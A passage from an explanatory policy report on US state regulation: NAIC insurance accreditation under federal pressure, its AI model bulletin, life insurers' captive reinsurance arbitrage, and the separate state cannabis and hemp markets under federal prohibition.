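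The NAIC revised its model law in June 2019 and made the change an accreditation standard starting on the federal deadline. All 50 states had passed the revised law by then, and the Treasury did not have to preempt any state's law.

This result was much more complete than the one in 1999, and the design of the threat probably explains much of the difference. Each state faced preemption individually, so none could rely on other states to meet the condition. The agreement also specified exactly what the law had to achieve. The technical subject helped too, because few voters have a view on reinsurance collateral and a legislature gave up little by copying the NAIC's text.

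### Whether the threats caused the convergence

The four episodes had different conditions and produced different amounts of uniformity.

| Episode | Federal threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarran-Ferguson Act, 1945 | Antitrust law applies from 1948 where states do not regulate | Rate laws in most states, but varying widely | Most states had the model laws by the early 1950s |
| Insolvencies of the 1980s | Bills for a federal solvency commission; no fixed deadline | No accredited states in early 1990 | 32 by December 1993; 47 by 2001; now all 50 |
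| Agent licensing, 1999 | National licensing body if a majority of states fail to act by 2002 | No reliable count | 35 reciprocal states in 2002 |
| Reinsurance collateral, 2017 | Preemption of each state that fails to act by September 2022 | None with the new text | All 50 |

Randall sees a repeated pattern in the first two. A crisis leads to talk of federal regulation, the NAIC promises national standards, and the states adopt enough of them to keep Congress away. When the threat passes, the states take back some of the authority they gave up. On this view, the threat made state rules converge but also limited how far they converged, because the real aim was to preserve state control.

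Randall concludes that accreditation "largely failed", and her best evidence is the kind of department that won it. Indiana's insurance department had been accredited since 1994. It ran on about $4 million a year while the state collected $140 million in insurance taxes, and it employed no actuaries. It received more than 21,000 consumer complaints between 1993 and 1997 and brought one disciplinary action in response. Meanwhile, New York had its accreditation suspended, although its department was one of the strongest in the country.

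The NAIC's defenders have a good reply, based largely on evidence from GAO, a former critic. Fogel told Congress in 1991 that the NAIC probably could not sustain its reforms once public interest faded, but GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2001) found that it had. Accreditation covered 47 states and the District of Columbia, a level of consistency "far superior to what existed before the program". State departments employed 471 financial analysts, up from 165 in 1990. From 1996, accreditation reviewers looked more closely at whether departments used their powers, not just whether they had them. Insurer insolvencies fell from 276 in 1986–1992 to 109 in 1993–2000, although GAO cautioned that several factors probably contributed.

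Randall was right that the NAIC retreated after 1994, but the retreat was smaller than she feared. The threat from Congress seems to explain why the accreditation program began when it did and spread so fast, but not why states such as Vermont, accredited in September 1995, still joined after Dingell lost his chairmanship. Easier standards were part of the reason. Insurers also had an interest in keeping their home states accredited, and the states had already hired the staff. A credible threat can start a system that survives after the threat has passed, provided the system gives local companies something to lose.

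A fraud uncovered in 1999 exposed a gap that remained in the standards, which did not cover how a state vetted the buyer of an insurer. Martin Frankel, a financier, secretly bought small insurers and looted them. The scheme ran for eight years, took about $200 million and brought down seven companies. Tennessee and Mississippi, which supervised several of them, both won accreditation in 1994, while the fraud was under way. GAO recommended that accreditation cover the vetting of buyers, and the NAIC's reviews now include it.

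Some defenders of state regulation count the threat of federal law as an advantage. Richard Stewart, a former New York commissioner whom Randall quotes, said that state regulators all know Congress could abolish them, and "it concentrates the mind wonderfully". That is probably true, but it is an awkward argument for leaving regulation to the states. If they perform best when Congress is about to replace them, a promise from Congress to leave them alone would make them worse. State regulators now rarely lose their accreditation. Only seven have ever had it suspended, according to Legis1, a legislative information service. The low number could mean that the program keeps standards high everywhere or that its reviewers are reluctant to fail their colleagues.

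### What the states never made uniform

The states aligned their insurance rules in the area Congress was threatening to take over, which in the 1990s was solvency. They did much less to align their rules on prices, policy wording and sales practices.

Most states require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, but they enforce this through different procedures. In a prior-approval state, an insurer needs the regulator's consent before it can charge a new rate. Under "file and use" it can charge the rate as soon as it has filed it, and under "use and file" it can charge the rate before filing. Other states leave most prices to competition. Many states have similar procedures for approving forms, which are the texts of the policies.

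A car insurer with a new pricing model could use it almost immediately in a use-and-file state. In California, where voters chose prior approval in 1988, the insurer might wait many months and have to change the model to get approval. It would have to run several versions at once and track which customers were under each. Slow approval can also leave prices below the cost of claims, and an insurer may respond by selling fewer policies in that state.

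In 2013 the Federal Insurance Office quoted a consultancy's estimate that state regulation added about $13 billion a year to insurers' costs. The estimate covers all state regulation, so the share due to rates and forms is unclear. It also leaves out any benefit of state regulation. Hurricanes, lawsuits and repair costs differ a lot between states, so a Florida regulator has good reason to examine home insurance rates differently than an Ohio regulator does.

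That defense is weaker for life insurance, because a life policy is much the same product everywhere. More than 40 states have joined a compact that lets an insurer file a life insurance or annuity product once and sell it in all of them. California and New York had not joined by 2025, so a national insurer still needed separate approvals in two of its biggest markets.

Differences in sales and claims practices, which regulators call market conduct, have hurt customers more directly. An NAIC subcommittee agreed unanimously in 1991 that accreditation should cover market conduct, but a former NAIC president warned of an industry backlash, and the standards never passed. A few years later Prudential faced a class action covering more than eight million policyholders over deceptive sales of life insurance. Randall notes that state regulators failed to detect the practices and acted only after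 private lawsuits and press reports exposed them. GAO confirmed in 2001 that accreditation still did not cover market conduct.

### The NAIC's bulletin on AI

The NAIC has applied its older methods to insurers' use of AI. It adopted principles in 2020 and a model bulletin in December 2023. The bulletin says that existing insurance law still applies when insurers use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover, handle claims or look for fraud. It also says each insurer should have a written program for governing and testing its AI systems, including those it buys from other companies.

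By December 2025, 25 states had implemented the bulletin, according to JD Supra's *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*. The NAIC says that more than half the states have adopted it "or similar guidance", which probably includes states such as New York and Colorado that wrote their own rules. Reaching 25 states in two years is fast for an NAIC model, partly because a bulletin is a commissioner's explanation of existing law and generally does not need a vote in the legislature. Unlike a statute, however, it cannot create duties that state law does not already support. Regulators are now testing a tool for examining insurers' AI systems, according to the NAIC staff brief *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026).

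In a December 2025 letter, the NAIC asked congressional leaders to reject any broad moratorium on state AI regulation, or at least to exempt insurance (NAIC 2025). It objected that earlier proposals defined AI so broadly that they could cover the spreadsheets insurers use to calculate rates. Hennosy also opposed the moratorium, but he mocked the NAIC for presenting its past as 150 years of harmonious consumer protection. He thought the history of McCarran-Ferguson would have made a better argument.

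In a footnote to its letter, the NAIC argues that state insurance laws might override a general AI moratorium under the McCarran-Ferguson Act's reverse preemption clause, because the moratorium would not specifically relate to the business of insurance. The NAIC presents this mainly as a source of uncertainty, since insurers would not know which rules applied until courts decided.

McCarran-Ferguson's protection would be incomplete in any case. To decide whether a practice is part of the business of insurance, courts ask whether it spreads policyholders' risk, is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and is limited to the insurance industry. Pricing and claims handling usually qualify. JD Supra warns that an insurer's use of AI in marketing, hiring or fraud detection might not, so a federal law could displace state rules on those uses even if it never mentioned insurance.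 Developing frontier models is not the business of insurance, so McCarran-Ferguson would not protect a state law on a frontier developer's safety practices.

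## Captive reinsurers: how life insurers used lenient states

Accreditation and risk-based capital made the states' solvency rules more alike in the 1990s, so a life insurer had less to gain by choosing a lax domicile. In the following decade, many of the largest insurers used lenient states in another way. The company that sold the policies stayed where it was but transferred its liabilities, on paper, to a captive reinsurer, a company in the same group that exists mainly to take on the group's own liabilities. The captive could be in any state or country with looser rules, which made this a much purer form of regulatory arbitrage than anything money transmitters managed.

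### How a captive frees capital

A life insurer records a reserve as a liability for future claims and must hold assets to match it. In January 2000 the NAIC adopted a model rule, Regulation XXX, that sharply raised reserves on new term life policies, which pay out only if the customer dies within a set number of years. A 2003 guideline, AXXX, did the same for some lifelong policies with guarantees. Both applied to the statutory accounts that insurers file with state regulators. Ordinary company accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which required much smaller reserves, closer to the expected cost of claims, and a captive could use the GAAP figure.

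Here is an example with invented numbers. A new life insurer has $40 million in bonds and sells term policies for $100 million. The statutory reserve on those policies is $130 million and the GAAP reserve is $90 million. The group then takes these steps:

1. The insurer pays its captive $100 million to take over all the policies.
2. The captive puts $90 million in bonds into a trust that backs the policies. It also gets a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, for $40 million.
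3. The trust and the letter add up to $130 million in collateral, which lets the insurer remove the entire reserve from its books.
4. The captive records a liability of only $90 million.

| $ million | Insurer before | Insurer after | Captive after | Group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and cash | 140 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Reserve | 130 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Capital left over | 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

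The group now has $50 million in spare capital instead of $10 million, although nobody has put in any money. It can pay some of the spare capital to shareholders or use it to support new policies. Customers keep the same policies from the same insurer, which owes them the full amount even if the captive fails.

The difference matters if claims are much worse than expected, say $130 million. Before the transfer, the insurer had set aside assets to cover the full amount. Afterward, the trust covers only $90 million, and the bank pays the other $40 million, then seeks repayment from a group that may already have spent the money.

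### Why states wanted the business

South Carolina passed a law in 2002 that let life insurers set up captive reinsurers. It added a special-purpose version in 2004, and Vermont followed with its own in 2007. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016), the main economic study of the practice, reports that 26 states had some version of the captive laws by 2013. The states were competing for jobs and tax revenue. Vermont required a captive to have only $250,000 in capital and let it count letters of credit as assets. Captives' financial statements were confidential, even from regulators in other states.

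The state that hosted a captive took on almost none of the risk. If the captive failed, its liabilities went back to the insurer that had sold the policies. If the insurer failed too, guaranty associations in the states where its customers lived had to pay them. A Vermont captive might therefore bring jobs to Vermont while any loss fell on Ohio and Texas.

Guaranty associations raise money by charging the surviving insurers, so companies that had never used a captive would help pay for those that had. Taxpayers would also pay a share, because insurers can deduct these charges from their taxes.

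Life insurers, like money transmitters, could not escape licensing by moving, because the company that sold the policies was licensed and supervised wherever its customers were. But the reserve rule depended on which company held the liability on its books, and an insurer could transfer a liability to a captive reinsurer in Vermont or Barbados without moving any customers, agents or offices.

The insurer's home regulator still had to accept the deal. Many agreed, probably because refusing would have left their insurers with higher costs than competitors in other states.

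### How much moved, and where

Koijen and Yogo used the yearly filings from 2002 to 2012 in which American life insurers list their reinsurance agreements. For each agreement, they could see who took on the liabilities, where that company was, and whether it belonged to the insurer's own group. They defined a shadow reinsurer as one that belonged to the insurer's group, had no rating from the agency A.M. Best, and was not "authorized", meaning it did not face the same capital and reporting rules as an insurer in the original insurer's home state. This definition is narrower than "captive", since some captives were authorized.

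The liabilities that life insurers held with shadow reinsurers grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012, more than the $270 billion they had passed to reinsurers outside their own groups. In 2012, 78 companies used shadow reinsurers and 443 did not, but the 78 had about half the market. They had moved 25 cents of every dollar they insured to shadow reinsurers, up from 2 cents.

In 2012, for example, MetLife's main New York company had passed on a net $39.1 billion of liabilities, nearly three times its own capital. Missouri Reinsurance, a MetLife captive in Barbados, had taken on $28.4 billion. The group as a whole had passed only $5.7 billion to reinsurers outside it.

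Lenient states gained a smaller share of reinsurance within insurance groups than offshore islands did. South Carolina and Vermont went from almost nothing to 19 percent of the total, and Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands went from 9 to 46 percent. The islands offered lower taxes as well as looser capital rules, and Koijen and Yogo could not separate the two benefits with public data.

### Cheaper policies, and perhaps riskier insurers

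Captives probably made life insurance cheaper. To estimate by how much, Koijen and Yogo collected price quotes for a standard ten-year, $1 million policy for a 30-year-old man and modeled how customers choose between insurers and what it costs each insurer to issue a policy. They estimate in a supplement to the article that shadow insurance lowers that cost by 13 percent. Without it, the average company using it in 2012 would have charged about 10 percent more, and the industry would have sold $6.8 billion less life insurance a year, a drop of 7 percent.

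These estimates assume that companies with captives did not have lower costs for some other reason. The model controls for size, profitability and credit rating, but companies that use captives could easily differ in other ways.

The effect on risk is harder to estimate because the captives' accounts were secret. Koijen and Yogo made two assumptions: that the captives had no capital of their own under statutory accounting, and that the policies they took on were as risky as the ones the insurer kept. They then put the liabilities back on the insurer's books. If *L* is what the insurer kept and *S* is what it moved, the corrected capital ratio is

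corrected ratio = reported ratio × *L* / (*L* + *S*).

An insurer that had moved a quarter of its liabilities would see a ratio of 208 percent fall to 208 × 0.75, or 156 percent. That is almost exactly what they found for the average company. (The ratio is A.M. Best's own measure, so it isn't comparable with the regulators' risk-based capital steps.)

| 2012 | As reported | With shadow insurance added back |
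|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio, average user | 208% | 155% |
| A.M. Best rating, average user | A | B+ |
| Chance of default within ten years, average user | About 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Expected loss, whole industry | $4.9 billion | $14.4 billion |

The higher loss equals about a quarter of what all the state guaranty funds could raise over ten years. The estimate is sensitive to the method. A 2014 draft of the same study put the figure as high as $70 billion, according to Harrington (2014), whose paper is on the website of the life insurers' trade association.

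Koijen and Yogo concede that they cannot tell whether captives made the industry riskier or merely offset inefficient rules and taxes. Companies with captives did not have lower credit ratings than similar companies without them. A.M. Best says its ratings already took captives into account. If so, the corrected figures count the risk twice. The ratings may instead have been too generous.

The best direct evidence comes from Iowa, which published its captives' accounts. Six of the eight captives had significantly negative capital under statutory accounting, and the eight together were $2.7 billion short in 2014. This supports the first assumption but doesn't show whether customers were in danger. The captive in the invented example had $100 million in assets against a $130 million reserve, so it would also look insolvent by that standard, even if its policies would end up costing only $90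 million.

### New York's investigation and the industry's reply

New York's Department of Financial Services could see accounts that the economists could not. After investigating for nearly a year, it reported in June 2013 that insurers were using captives to spend reserves on other things and to inflate the capital ratios they gave regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers’ Use of ‘Shadow Insurance’ Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013). The department examined 80 insurers based in New York and found that 17 of them, which it did not name, had shifted $48 billion in this way, according to Associated Press' *New York faults 17 life insurers for shifting risk* (2013).

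Some of the collateral was worse than in the invented example. The department found letters of credit that came with conditions and a guarantee from the insurer's own parent company. In other cases no bank was involved, and the only backing was the parent's promise, which added nothing to what the group already owed.

The department had stopped approving such deals in October 2011, but that affected only the insurers it supervised, so it called for a national moratorium, which other states would have had to join. Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who later wrote the BitLicense, complained to the Treasury in November 2014 of "the gaming of varying insurance laws and regulations", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Adopts New Rules for Insurance Captive Companies*.

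The president of the captive industry's trade association objected that New York was condemning many different arrangements "with a broad brush" (BestWire, *Groups Criticize NY Call for National Moratorium on Captive Approval*, 2013). New York's report cited no case in which a customer's claim had gone unpaid.

Life insurers' better argument was that the reserve rules were excessive. Regulation XXX made them hold money against claims that were very unlikely to come, and a captive let them put that money to use. Even the regulators partly agreed. NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies* explains that insurers turned to captives where "reserves are viewed as excessive or redundant". Harrington (2015), in *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance*, describes the basic problem as a balance between safety and the cost of coverage. A reserve that is far too large raises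 prices for no good reason.

The insurers were probably right that Regulation XXX required too much in reserves, but that doesn't excuse how they got around it. Regulators can lower an excessive requirement openly for every insurer. Insurers instead used captives to lower their reserves in secret, which mostly helped large companies that could afford to set captives up, while hundreds of smaller insurers carried the full reserve.

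Annuity liabilities passed within insurance groups more than doubled between 2007 and 2012, from $91 billion to $197 billion. Excessive life insurance reserves also cannot explain this growth, because Regulation XXX did not cover annuities. Koijen and Yogo suggest that insurers were smoothing their reserves during the financial crisis, when volatile markets had pushed up the statutory reserves for some annuities. Insurers may have relied on captives most when capital was scarce, which is when a regulator would most want to see their real financial position.

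### The NAIC's two repairs

The NAIC allowed captives to continue, but in December 2014 it adopted Actuarial Guideline 48, which took effect two weeks later. The guideline set a uniform way to calculate the reserve a captive really needed and specified which assets had to back it. Neither rule had existed before, according to the Society of Actuaries (2015).

If its method gave $105 million for the policies in the invented example, the group would have to hold at least that much in approved assets as security, up from $90 million. A letter of credit could still cover the other $25 million of the statutory reserve. The requirement applied to the reinsurance deal itself, so an insurer could not avoid it by choosing a different state for the captive.

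The guideline covered only new deals, and only the types of life insurance that Regulations XXX and AXXX had made expensive, so it did not apply to annuities or existing deals.

The second repair changed the reserve rule to principle-based reserving, under which insurers calculate reserves partly from their own experience and models rather than from a single formula. If that brought the statutory reserve in the example down from $130 million to about $105 million, the insurer would have little reason to use a captive. Accredited states have had to use the new system since January 2020, and the NAIC reports that it has "substantially reduced the incentive" for these deals. The NAIC is judging its own reform, but its reasoning is sound. The states ended much of this arbitrage by moving the strict rule closer to the lenient one, eighteen years after South Carolina's law.

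### The move offshore

Reinsurance abroad has kept growing, and much of it now involves annuities. According to Morgan Stanley analysts quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *‘Asset-intensive’ annuity reinsurance has NAIC’s attention*, the reserves that insurers move off their books through reinsurance grew 65 percent in five years. The amount going to reinsurers outside the United States had more than tripled since 2018, compared with 31 percent growth for American reinsurers. The analysts said going offshore offers easier reserve requirements, freedom to choose investments, and lower taxes.

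These figures cover more than shadow insurance, because they include reinsurers that insurers do not own. Some of the growth has come from sidecars, which are reinsurance companies that outside investors fund to take a share of an insurer's business. Unlike a captive, a sidecar can move real risk to those investors. But most of Bermuda's life and annuity sidecars don't disclose what assets they hold, and the market for them has quadrupled since 2021, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin*.

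Insurers also still make the older kind of deal. In October 2026 the insurer CNO moved a third block of reserves in three years to its own captive in Bermuda (Rosanes 2026, *CNO moves Colonial Penn reserves to Bermuda in third captive deal*).

The NAIC started with disclosure. Actuarial Guideline 55, which it adopted in August 2025, makes insurers test whether the assets behind certain reinsurance deals would be enough to pay the claims. The first reports were due in April 2026. Hilton reports in *NAIC committee unanimously passes reinsurance asset-testing guideline* that, as a concession to the industry, regulators would not take coordinated action in response to a bad result.

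That restraint lasted about a year. In August 2026, after reviewing the reports, members of an NAIC committee expressed a "general belief" that "immediate action is needed", according to Willkie's *NAIC Committee Proposes Reinsurance RBC and Reporting Changes* (2026). The committee asked for two changes to risk-based capital, targeted for year-end 2027. One would make American insurers hold more capital when they reinsure business outside the "reciprocal jurisdictions", the places whose insurance supervision American regulators recognize. The other would give more weight to reinsurers' weak credit ratings.

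American regulators cannot set capital rules for a company in the Cayman Islands, so they plan to charge the American insurer that does business with it. Kent (2026) reports in *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules* that Cayman's reinsurers asked the NAIC in October to reconsider. Bermuda, unlike Cayman, is on the NAIC (2025) list of reciprocal jurisdictions, so an insurer could avoid the first charge by moving its business from Cayman to Bermuda.

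## Cannabis and hemp: separate state markets under a federal ban

A life insurer could move a liability from New York to Vermont with some paperwork, but a cannabis grower in Oregon cannot legally send any of the crop to Washington, even though both states license the trade. Forty states have legalized medical marijuana, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) counts 24 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have lifted some of their criminal penalties for recreational use. Recreational sales remain a federal crime, as medical sales were until April 2026.

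"Marijuana" is the legal term for cannabis with more than a trace of THC, the compound that causes the high. Cannabis with a trace or less is hemp, which Congress legalized in 2018.

### How states permit what Congress forbids

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use. Nobody may produce or possess these drugs outside approved research. California voters legalized medical use of marijuana anyway in 1996.

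*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) tested whether the federal ban applied to people who obeyed such a state law. Federal agents had destroyed six plants that Diane Monson grew at home for her own medical use. She and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover marijuana that was never sold and never left California. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. It reasoned that home-grown marijuana, taken together, could affect the national market that Congress was trying to eliminate.

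The ruling let federal agents keep making arrests, but under the anti-commandeering rule California did not have to help them. State and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests, so a state that repeals its own ban removes most of the practical risk to users.

Federal agents can find a licensed shop much more easily than a user, so the industry also needed some assurance from federal prosecutors. In August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent prosecutors a memorandum listing eight enforcement priorities, which included preventing sales to minors, profits for criminal gangs, and the movement of marijuana out of states where it was legal. According to the Washington State Legislature, the memorandum also described the need for states to have "strong and effective regulatory and enforcement systems". This amounted to an informal bargain in which states got some leeway if they tightly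 controlled the trade and kept it inside their borders.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memorandum in January 2018, but prosecutors mostly continued to leave state-licensed businesses alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent administrations have not made prosecuting them a priority.

Medical programs have firmer protection. In every budget since fiscal year 2015, Congress has included a spending condition, called a rider, that bars the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Courts have read this as a bar on prosecuting people who follow those laws. The rider does not cover recreational marijuana or make medical sales legal under federal law. If Congress failed to renew it, prosecutors could in principle charge a company for sales made while the rider was in force.

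### A closed market in each state

Every state with a legal cannabis market bans imports from the others. The Reason Foundation's *The case for interstate marijuana commerce right now* calls the resulting markets "entirely balkanized" and notes that a customer in Massachusetts cannot legally buy a product from California or Oregon, where growing conditions are better. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that wants interstate trade, but nobody seriously disputes its description. Bloomberg Law's *Interstate cannabis markets can thrive by using commerce clause* also says that anything a state's legal shops sell must come from plants grown in that state.

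A cannabis company that expands into a new state has to duplicate its whole business, while a money transmitter only has to repeat its paperwork. To sell the same chocolate bar in ten states, a cannabis company needs separate licenses, a place to grow or buy marijuana, a kitchen, and laboratory tests in each one. It cannot build one large factory to supply them all from wherever land and electricity are cheap.

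Closed borders also keep surpluses within a state. By 2019 Oregon's growers had produced so much cannabis that, by one estimate, residents would have needed more than six years to use it all. The growers could not legally sell any of it in states with higher prices, so they had a strong reason to sell it illegally. To estimate the cost of closed borders well, we would have to compare these state markets with a national legal market, which has never existed.

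Oregon in 2019, California in 2022 and later Washington passed laws that would let them trade cannabis with other states where it is legal. Trade can begin only after a trigger such as a change in federal law or some assurance that the Justice Department will tolerate it. No legal interstate market has opened.

The closed borders do help regulators. A grower cannot move to the state with the weakest rules and ship to everyone else, which is roughly what insurers did with captives. A strict state also cannot burden the rest of the country, as New York could with the BitLicense. California's cannabis rules affect very little beyond what Californians buy. States can therefore experiment freely, but they give up economies of scale.

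### Banks and the tax rule known as 280E

A bank that accepts a recreational cannabis shop's deposits is handling the proceeds of a federal crime. Treasury guidance from 2014 lets banks do this if they file regular reports on the customer, but many have decided the business is not worth the trouble. *Costs of cannabis testing compliance*, a study of California's testing rules, lists lack of access to mainstream banks among the obstacles for companies that fully comply with state law. For years, Congress has considered a bill to protect the banks but has not enacted it.

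Section 280E of the federal tax code denies deductions to any business that traffics in Schedule I or II drugs. Congress enacted it in 1982 in response to a 1981 Tax Court decision that let a Minneapolis drug dealer deduct ordinary business expenses, including the cost of a small scale. Such a business can still subtract the cost of the goods it sells, but not its rent, advertising or the wages of its sales staff.

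Here is an invented example of two shops with identical accounts, one of which sells marijuana.

| | Ordinary shop | Marijuana shop under 280E |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of goods | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Rent, wages and other expenses | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Actual profit before tax | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Taxable income | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Federal tax at 21 percent | $105,000 | $420,000 |
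| Left after tax | $395,000 | $80,000 |

The marijuana shop pays 84 percent of its profit in federal tax. If its other expenses were $300,000 higher, its profit would fall to $200,000, but it would still owe $420,000.

Both problems come from the conflict between state and federal law, so identical state laws would not solve them. They are poor evidence of the burdens of a patchwork, though people who complain about cannabis regulation often don't separate them from problems caused by differences between state laws.

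### Washington's border shops

States can stop companies from shipping marijuana across the border more easily than they can stop customers from driving across it to buy some. The best evidence comes from *Federalism, Partial Prohibition, and Cross-Border Sales* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2020), which studies the change on October 1, 2015, when Oregon let its medical dispensaries start selling to all adults. Washington's legal shops had opened in July 2014.

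Economists used Washington's tracking data on legal marijuana sales to study shops near the Oregon border. Sales there fell by more than a third almost immediately after shops opened in Oregon. If the Washington shops had served only Washington residents, the drop should have been much smaller. Many of their customers had apparently been Oregonians who bought marijuana in Washington and took it home, which both federal law and Washington's rules prohibited. The economists found a similar pattern in where the shops' online reviewers lived.

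Some of the lost customers might have been Washingtonians who started shopping in Oregon. Oregon did not tax these early sales until January 2016, while Washington had a 37 percent excise tax. But Oregon's dispensaries could at first sell new customers only small amounts of dried flower, seeds and young plants, so anyone who wanted an edible still had a reason to shop in Washington.

Either way, enough marijuana crossed the border for one state's decision to change another state's sales and tax revenue. Washington had been collecting tax on marijuana that people used in Oregon, while Oregon dealt with any harm it caused. But this kind of arbitrage is limited because most people will not drive three hours to save a few dollars, and Washington did not have to match Oregon's lower taxes to keep its industry alive.

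### Different limits on contaminants

The Environmental Protection Agency limits how much of each pesticide may remain on lettuce or apples, but it has set no such limits for marijuana, so each state had to set its own. Maxwell Leung, an Arizona State University researcher who compared the state rules in 2022, told Michigan Public (2025) that about 30 states together regulated more than 600 contaminants, but that each regulated only 60 to 120.

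Part of that gap comes from states choosing different substances to limit. Oregon, the first state with comprehensive rules on pesticides in cannabis, set limits for 59 of them. California set stricter limits for 66, according to the chemistry paper *A LC-MS/MS method with electrospray ionization and atmospheric pressure chemical ionization source*.

*Regulatory status of pesticide residues in cannabis* surveyed state medical cannabis programs and obtained pesticide limits for 27 states and the District of Columbia. Six of the states, including Illinois and Ohio, borrowed the federal limits for food. A sample in those states had to meet the strictest food limit for each of up to 400 pesticides, which suggests that Leung's range describes most states rather than all. Three other states did not require pesticide testing, and three gave the researchers no clear answer.

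Regulators wrote the pesticide limits for food to cover what people eat. Smoking sends a pesticide to the lungs, and heat can turn it into a different chemical. Few state agencies can do the toxicology needed to set a good limit for smoked marijuana by themselves, but a single national body could do it once for every state.

These differences probably cost companies less than they would in a national market, because a company that already has to grow separately for Oregon and California can follow each state's pesticide list without splitting up a shared supply. Customers are affected more, since a patient in one state may inhale a contaminant that a neighboring state's regulators would have caught. The surveys only count rules, so they do not measure how many people got sick because their state's list was shorter.

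### Inflated labels and laboratory shopping

Customers often judge marijuana by its percentage of THC, and stronger flower sells for more. The grower usually chooses and pays the laboratory that measures the THC. A laboratory that reports high numbers, or rarely fails a batch for mold, can win business from more careful competitors. People in the industry call growers' search for such laboratories "laboratory shopping." Large AI developers will also choose and pay their own auditors under Illinois's law.

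Several studies have checked labels in Colorado, which allows a product's THC to differ from its label by up to 15 percent.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwabe and colleagues, 2023 | 23 flower samples from 10 shops | Average THC of 15 percent; about 70 percent of samples fell more than 15 percent below their labels |
| University of Colorado Boulder, 2025 | Flower and concentrates from shops across the state | 56.7 percent of flower and 96 percent of concentrates were within 15 percent of their labels |
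| *Commercial cannabis product testing*, 2026 | 74 flower, concentrate and edible samples donated by users | Labels were higher than measured THC overall |

*Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) found the most alarming results, but its sample was small and came from one part of the state. The 2025 study was the largest yet of flower labels, according to MJBizDaily's *THC potency inflated in most Colorado marijuana flower, study shows*. The average gap was modest, since flower labels claimed 22.5 percent THC and tests found 20.8 percent, but more than four in ten flower products missed the 15 percent margin. CU Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted?* (2025) reports that most of the inaccurate labels claimed too much THC. In *Commercial cannabis product testing*, users supplied the samples, so some of the marijuana may have been old, and THC breaks down over time.

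Natural variation may explain part of the difference between flower and concentrates. Buds on a single plant vary in strength, so some flower labels will be wrong even if everyone is honest, while a concentrate is much more uniform. But natural variation should make labels too low about as often as too high, and the errors lean heavily toward overstating strength, which raises the price.

That still does not prove that growers are shopping for lenient laboratories. A grower could get the same result from an honest laboratory by sending it only the best buds. Schwabe and colleagues mention reports of laboratory shopping, but their tests could not show who had caused the inflated numbers.

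Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State*, compared the state's largest laboratories and found that some consistently reported more THC than others, even after accounting for differences in the products they tested. Zoorob later found that suspiciously many results in Washington and Nevada were just above 20 percent THC, a round number that appeals to customers. Natural variation between plants would not explain a cluster at that number. Together, these findings show that growers had lenient laboratories available and a good reason to choose them. A direct test of whether growers did so would follow individual growers as they switched laboratories.

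Growers shop for laboratories within a single state, because their product has to stay there for testing. This is regulatory arbitrage, but the patchwork did not create it. A uniform national testing standard would have the same weakness if growers still picked the laboratory. The obvious check is to buy products off the shelf and retest them, as the researchers did, and it works best if the state chooses who retests them.

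### Residency rules in federal court

Many states reserved cannabis licenses for their own residents or gave residents an advantage in getting them. Outside investors have sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, and in most industries they would probably win. In 2019 the Supreme Court struck down a Tennessee law that required liquor store owners to have lived in the state for two years, even though the Constitution gives states special powers over alcohol. Federal courts disagree about whether the clause also applies to a market that Congress has banned.

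The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled in 2022 that the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state discrimination against interstate commerce, applies to cannabis. The case concerned Maine's requirement that officers and directors of medical dispensaries be state residents. Two of the three judges reasoned that an interstate market existed despite the federal ban, and that Congress had acknowledged it by passing the medical spending rider. The third judge dissented, arguing that a doctrine meant to preserve competition between states makes no sense in a market that Congress wants to eliminate. In 2025 the Second Circuit sided with out-of-state applicants in a recreational case over New York's preference for applicants with marijuana convictions under New York law.

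Todd Brinkmeyer, an Idaho resident, wanted to own a share of a licensed cannabis business in Washington State but could not meet the state's residency requirement. In *Brinkmeyer v. Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for the state. The judge took much the same view as the dissenter in the Maine case, that the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect trade in something federal law forbids.

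The First Circuit had the more realistic view of the industry, since large companies already own cannabis businesses in many states. But its reasoning is hard to limit to ownership. If the Constitution protects an outsider's right to own a shop in Maine, it might also protect an outsider's right to sell marijuana to that shop, and a ban on imports is more openly protectionist than a residency rule. A court that struck down an import ban would remove a state barrier to shipments that are federal crimes. Judges will probably avoid that for as long as they can, so outsiders may win the right to invest in a state's market long before they can ship anything to it.

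### The hemp loophole

Companies found a much easier way to sell intoxicating products nationwide by making them from hemp. The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp from the definition of marijuana. It defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight, and included "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers" of the plant. Delta-9 is the main intoxicating compound in marijuana, but other compounds can also get people high.

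The definition allowed at least three kinds of product that Congress had not planned for:

- Chemists could extract CBD, a hemp compound that does not intoxicate, and convert it into delta-8 THC, a close relative of delta-9. They could also make compounds such as THC-O and HHC.
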